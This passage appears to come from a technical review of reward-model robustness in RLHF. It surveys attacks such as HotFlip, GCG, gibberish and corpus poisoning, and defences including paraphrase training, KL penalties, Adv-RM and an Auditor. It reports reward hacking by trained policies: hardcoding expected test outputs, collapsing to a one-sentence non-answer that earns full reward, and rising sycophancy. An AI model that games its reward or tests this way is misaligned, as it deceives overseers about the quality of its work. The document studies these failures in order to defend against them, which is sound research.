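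Results for retrievers are more modest. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025), training a retriever on 7,000 of the paper's attack texts lowered the rate at which the attack reached first place by a relative 7.9%, so a rate of 50% would become about 46%. *RAGuard* (2026) reports almost no benefit on an unfamiliar medical collection, where the attack's success rate fell from 0.8% to 0.7%. But the retriever found so few relevant documents there, and the attack succeeded so rarely, that the test couldn't have shown much.

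*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) replaces the fixed recipe with a generator model that learns to corrupt correct reasoning steps so that the reward model still accepts them. The attack can then change as the reward model improves.

### Two different results for paraphrase training

Paraphrase training looked much more promising in an earlier study, *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025). The study applied 28 transformations to the prompts and responses of RewardBench, a predecessor of RewardBench 2. These included typing errors, back-translation, extra quotation marks and changes to the format of mathematical answers. None should change which response is better, yet leading reward models often reversed their preferences.

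Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model on responses with human ratings $s$, using the loss

$$\bigl(r(x,y)-s\bigr)^2+\alpha\bigl(r(x,y)-r(x,\hat y)\bigr)^2$$

where $\hat y$ is a paraphrase of the response $y$ and $\alpha=10$. The table compares this model with one trained without the second term.

| Type of prompt | Original texts: standard | Original texts: with paraphrase term | Transformed texts: standard | Transformed texts: with paraphrase term |
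| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, the transformations lowered the standard model's accuracy by 16.6 percentage points and that of the model trained with the paraphrase term by 8.7. Wu and colleagues describe this as cutting the drop roughly in half, but more than half of the difference between the two drops comes from lower accuracy on the original texts, and the rest from higher accuracy on the transformed ones. On safety prompts, the paraphrase term lowered accuracy on both the original and the transformed texts.

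Three of the four categories still showed a real gain, which extended well beyond paraphrases. The Chat Hard drop caused by paraphrases barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the average drop from the other transformations fell from 17.1 to 8.9. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples, with the same ratings as the originals, helped less than the extra term.

In contrast, Tamber and colleagues found correlations between 0.01 and 0.14 for paraphrase training on reward models. One reason for the difference is that *reWordBench* uses the same transformations for every model, while a beam search looks for whatever raises a particular model's score. Wu and colleagues expected attacks tailored to a model to do more damage.

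The strength of the training may also have mattered. Tamber and colleagues used weights between about 0.0005 and 0.002 for reward models, thousands of times smaller than Wu and colleagues' $\alpha=10$, though the weights aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different base losses and score scales. Tamber and colleagues could probably have increased the weight further. At their highest paraphrase setting, the held-out loss was still lower than without adversarial training, and Wu and colleagues found that robustness to one unrelated transformation kept improving as $\alpha$ increased.

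Weak training is a less convincing explanation for the reranker. Its highest paraphrase weight was 0.5, and at that setting HotFlip needed only 48 steps, down from 62 without adversarial training. Running the beam search on the reward model from *reWordBench* would show whether strong paraphrase training resists a searched attack. Until then, developers can reasonably use paraphrases to make a reward model more consistent under ordinary rewording, but shouldn't rely on them to defend against attackers.

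## When the attacker is a language model trained on the reward

A reward model's most important adversary is the policy being trained on its scores, which writes whole responses. Developers can harden the reward model against edited texts, but the policy searches differently from an edit attack, so the reward model may resist one and not the other.

### How a policy searches

During RLHF, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the training algorithm compares their rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, gives response $i$ the advantage

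$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

and makes responses with positive advantages more likely. Suppose a chatbot drafts four emails to the landlord that score 1, 1, 1 and 3. The fourth gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If the fourth scored higher only because it flatters the landlord, the update makes flattery more likely. The same parameters produce every response, so flattery may also become more common in answers to other prompts.

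A policy keeps what it has learned from one text to the next, unlike a beam search, which starts again for each text. Beigi and colleagues trained a policy to exploit a reward model on coding tasks, where a model can cheat by hardcoding the outputs that the tests expect. The policy's rate of sycophancy, defined here as abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training never rewarded it.

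A policy can only learn from responses it samples, so it rarely finds the kind of garbled text that HotFlip produces.

### The KL penalty

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_0$ for the starting model. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\Vert\pi_0),\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\Vert\pi_0)=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

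The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward each nat costs. Expanding the logarithm gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)+\beta\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\big]+\beta H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, which is higher when its responses vary more. The policy therefore does best with text that scores well and that the starting model finds likely. HotFlip and character edits have no such preference.

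Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, calculated how much this matters for token attacks. They ran a faster version of GCG on a reward model called Starling 7B. The best text it found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2, their starting model. A policy that used this text in 1% of its responses would have a divergence of

$$0.01\times(\log 0.01+1339.7)\approx13.35\text{ nats}$$

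and would raise its average reward by less than 0.03. For the same 13.35 nats, a policy could always give a response that the starting model gives once in about 630,000 tries. The penalty thus makes gibberish very expensive but leaves plenty of room for rare, fluent responses that exploit the reward model.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this obstacle in their gibberish attack by setting $\beta$ to zero and scrambling the attacker's ordinary writing into gibberish. With the shuffled Llama vocabulary, 9 of 800 responses beat GPT-5's answers before training, and all of them did afterwards. This shows that the reward model has a serious fault, but an ordinary policy would be much less likely to find it.

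The penalty can also fail in theory. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values aren't rare enough, a policy can gain unlimited reward with almost no divergence from the starting model. Suppose the starting model has a one in a trillion chance of writing a response with a mistaken reward of one million. Raising that chance to one in 100,000 adds 10 to the average reward and only about 0.00015 nats to the divergence. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues sampled mostly appeared to have light tails. In that case, they prove good results only when the reward's errors are also independent of true quality, which they think is unlikely in practice.

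A tester can make a borrowed attack more like a policy by adding $\beta\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$ to the score that the search maximises. The search would then tend to find faults that occur in fluent text, but it would still treat each prompt separately.

### Three tests of process reward models

Tiwari and colleagues tested process reward models with fixed edits, then optimised tokens, then a trained policy. Their results are the most direct evidence on whether simpler attacks predict what a policy will do.

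For the fixed edits, GPT-4o altered solutions or questions without reference to the reward model. Rephrasing a solution should barely change its reward, and it lowered the average by only 0.01 on the Qwen model and 0.02 on Skywork-7B. Changing the numbers in the question, so that the solution no longer fitted, lowered it by 0.85 on Qwen and 0.45 on Skywork-7B. When GPT-4o inserted a false assumption, the reward fell by 0.78 on Qwen but only 0.15 on Skywork-7B.

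For the last test, Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, with the process reward as its only feedback. They summarise the result as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the two training runs went differently.

| Process reward model | Fixed edits | Optimised tokens | Trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
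| Skywork-1.5B | Not run | Reward tripled on new problems | Reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, accuracy peaked at 3–4% |
| Skywork-7B | Missed many false assumptions | Reward barely changed | Not run |
| Qwen-7B | Penalised most inserted errors | Reward fell slightly on new problems | Reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps, accuracy fell to 0% |

The token attack correctly indicated that Skywork-1.5B was vulnerable, but it did not reveal the vulnerability of Qwen-7B, which the policy exploited completely. The policy stopped solving problems and answered every one with a single sentence saying that it would work step by step. That sentence contains no mathematical error, so a reward based on the worst step does not penalise it.

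The token attack couldn't have found this exploit because it couldn't remove the flawed solution. One of the fixed edits, removing the question, came closer to finding it, since that edit had barely lowered Qwen's reward. A KL penalty might not have prevented the collapse, because a short, ordinary sentence adds far fewer nats to the penalty than gibberish does. Testers should include some empty or evasive responses alongside any borrowed attack.

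The policy trained on Skywork-1.5B kept writing solutions, and Tiwari and colleagues measured how much of its reward gain came from style. Its average reward on new problems rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 afterwards. Rephrasing the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics reduced the average to 0.472. They therefore attribute 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, to style. This percentage applies only to Skywork-1.5B. The other 57% isn't necessarily better reasoning, since the policy still got nearly every answer wrong.

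In the Skywork run, the reward rose greatly without a matching improvement in the answers. But the low accuracy doesn't show that a bad reward prevented the policy from learning mathematics. AIME has 30 problems a year, so an accuracy of 3–4% is about one correct answer, and a model this small might not manage more even with a perfect reward.

Only two models went through both the token attack and policy training, and the token attack predicted the result of training for one of them. Two models are too few to estimate how often such predictions succeed, but they show that a failed token attack doesn't prove a reward model is safe to train on.

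### Policies trained on hardened reward models

Tamber and colleagues trained policies on reward models that they had hardened with the combined method, and compared them with policies trained on an ordinary reward model. The policies started from Llama chat models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and each reward model was built on the same Llama model as its policy. They used KL coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02.

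At both sizes, policies trained on hardened reward models generally drifted less from the starting model. The KL divergence per token was highest with the ordinary reward model, lower with medium-strength hardening and lowest with high-strength hardening.

Gemini 3 Flash compared the 8-billion-parameter policies' responses to 1,774 prompts from the WildBench and Arena-Hard benchmarks. It judged each pair in both orders, to reduce the effect of any preference for the response shown first. The table compares the policies trained on hardened reward models with those trained on the ordinary one.

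| Hardening | KL coefficient | Wins | Ties | Losses | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% | +0.07 |
| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% | +0.10 |
| High | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% | +0.07 |
| High | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% | +0.10 |

All four differences are statistically significant but small. The hardened versions won 52% to 54% of comparisons, excluding ties. Most of the improvement over the original chat model came from RLHF itself. With a coefficient of 0.01, the average score against the original model was +0.29 for the ordinary reward model and +0.34 for either hardened one.

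The significance tests cover variation between prompts, not between training runs, so repeated runs might give a different result. The results also depend on a single judge, Gemini 3 Flash. If it shares a bias with the reward models, such as one toward heavily formatted answers, it could score a policy higher for exploiting that bias.

Tamber and colleagues interpret the lower drift and the extra wins as signs of less reward hacking. But they didn't measure hacking directly, and the results with different coefficients fit this explanation poorly. A lower coefficient gives the policy more freedom to exploit the reward model, so hacking should do more damage at 0.01 than at 0.02. But with the ordinary reward model, the policy did better against the original chat model at 0.01 (+0.29) than at 0.02 (+0.21), and the advantage of hardening was slightly smaller at the lower coefficient. The runs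 may have ended before hacking did much overall harm. If so, the hardened reward models may simply have given better feedback on ordinary responses.

One result does favour robustness as the explanation. The high-strength reward model predicted ordinary preferences worse than the ordinary one, as its higher held-out loss showed, yet its policies still won. Tracking accuracy on problems with checkable answers throughout training would test this more directly. Hacking would appear as a rising reward while accuracy stalled or fell.

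### Training a policy to find faults

An ordinary policy finds faults only by accident. Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, trains a policy to look for them. It uses two reward models, the target $R_1$ and a second model $R_2$, and gives the attacker the reward

$$R_{\text{adv}}=\begin{cases}R_1-\lambda R_2&\text{if }R_1>T(x)\\R_1-C&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score the target gives the starting model's responses to the prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that a response below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ between 8 and 12.

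Suppose $\lambda=10$ and the threshold is 0. A response that scores 1.5 on the target and −2 on the second model gets a reward of 21.5, while one that scores 2 on both gets −18. The attacker therefore learns to write responses that score well on the target and very low on the second model. The assumption is that such responses are usually of poor quality. When Bukharin and colleagues removed the threshold, the attack's success rate on training prompts fell from 93% to zero.

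They also compared Adv-RM with the synonym attack TextFooler and with an ordinary policy that they trained for three times the best number of steps. The table shows how often human judges agreed that a high-scoring response was worse.

| Reward model | TextFooler | Overtrained ordinary policy | Adv-RM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork 27B | 19.6% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Nemotron 70B | 13.2% | 23.6% | 83.0% |
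| Nemotron 340B | 17.9% | 17.7% | 78.9% |

Adv-RM was clearly the best at finding faults. But the comparison is less useful for judging borrowed attacks in general, because TextFooler got at most 100 attempts per response, far fewer than the beam searches of Tamber and colleagues made. Bukharin and colleagues did not test HotFlip or GCG.

Adv-RM can also exaggerate the danger. In a separate test with a simulated human preference, the overtrained policy's responses were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. An attacker rewarded for finding disagreements will find faults that an ordinary training run might never reach.

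### Which attacks make better training data

To harden a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each successful attack with a good ordinary response to the same prompt. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, trained a new reward model and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding more pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another.

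Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with ordinary RLHF. Unlike Tamber and colleagues, Bukharin and colleagues also tracked the score from their imperfect "gold" judge throughout training in their simulated setting. That score showed much less reward hacking, although the best policy improved only slightly.

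Two rounds of the method tripled the compute required for RLHF, from 224 to 672 A100 GPU hours, far more than Tamber and colleagues needed for the combined training of a smaller reward model.

In 2026, Beigi and colleagues compared Adv-RM with other defences. They trained policies from Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks and measured a different kind of hacking in each. The table shows the results, with helpfulness measured on the sycophancy task.

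| Training | Sycophancy | Response length (tokens) | Cheating on coding tasks | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 44.8 |
| No defence | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 79.2 |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% | 70.1 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% | 66.9 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 72.8 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 70.4 |
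| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 78.6 |

The KL penalty reduced all three kinds of hacking but also made the policy less helpful. Adv-RM did better on every measure but still left a lot of sycophancy, which Beigi and colleagues attribute to its reliance on disagreement between reward models. Two reward models trained on the same data may both score flattery highly, so the Adv-RM attacker gets no reward for a flattering response.

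Their own Hacker policy maximises the target's score while avoiding detection by the Auditor, a second model that takes the reward model's internal representation as input. Retraining on the Hacker's responses reduced hacking more than Adv-RM did, though with slightly less helpfulness. The Auditor worked best when it stayed active during RLHF, multiplying each reward by a power of its estimated probability that the response was genuine. With an exponent of 2, a reward of 0.9 becomes 0.71 if that probability is 0.89, but only 0.04 if it is 0.21.

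Another way to avoid shared biases is to check the attacks against known answers. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, the attacker earns a point only if its altered step is wrong according to a reference solution and the reward model accepts it. Using the resulting reward model to choose between reasoning steps raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest competing reward model. This approach requires a reference solution, so it suits mathematics better than open-ended tasks such as writing emails.

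None of these studies compared the policies that result from training one reward model on HotFlip or character edits and another on a policy's attacks. Tamber and colleagues point out that nobody had tested Adv-RM's reward models against standard edit attacks, but they didn't either. A fair comparison would give both methods the same starting reward model and amount of compute, then run RLHF on tasks with checkable answers. Until someone does this, borrowed edits are the training data that takes less compute to generate, and a trained attacker is more likely to produce fluent text that exposes faults a policy can exploit.

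Developers should also include some reinforcement learning in their tests. Malik and colleagues found that a high benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF results, and *EvoRS* (2026) argues for evaluating rewards on responses that a policy writes during training. This need not require much more computing than a thorough edit attack. Tamber and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy in about 20 hours on four L40S GPUs, compared with 24 hours on one H100 for their HotFlip test.
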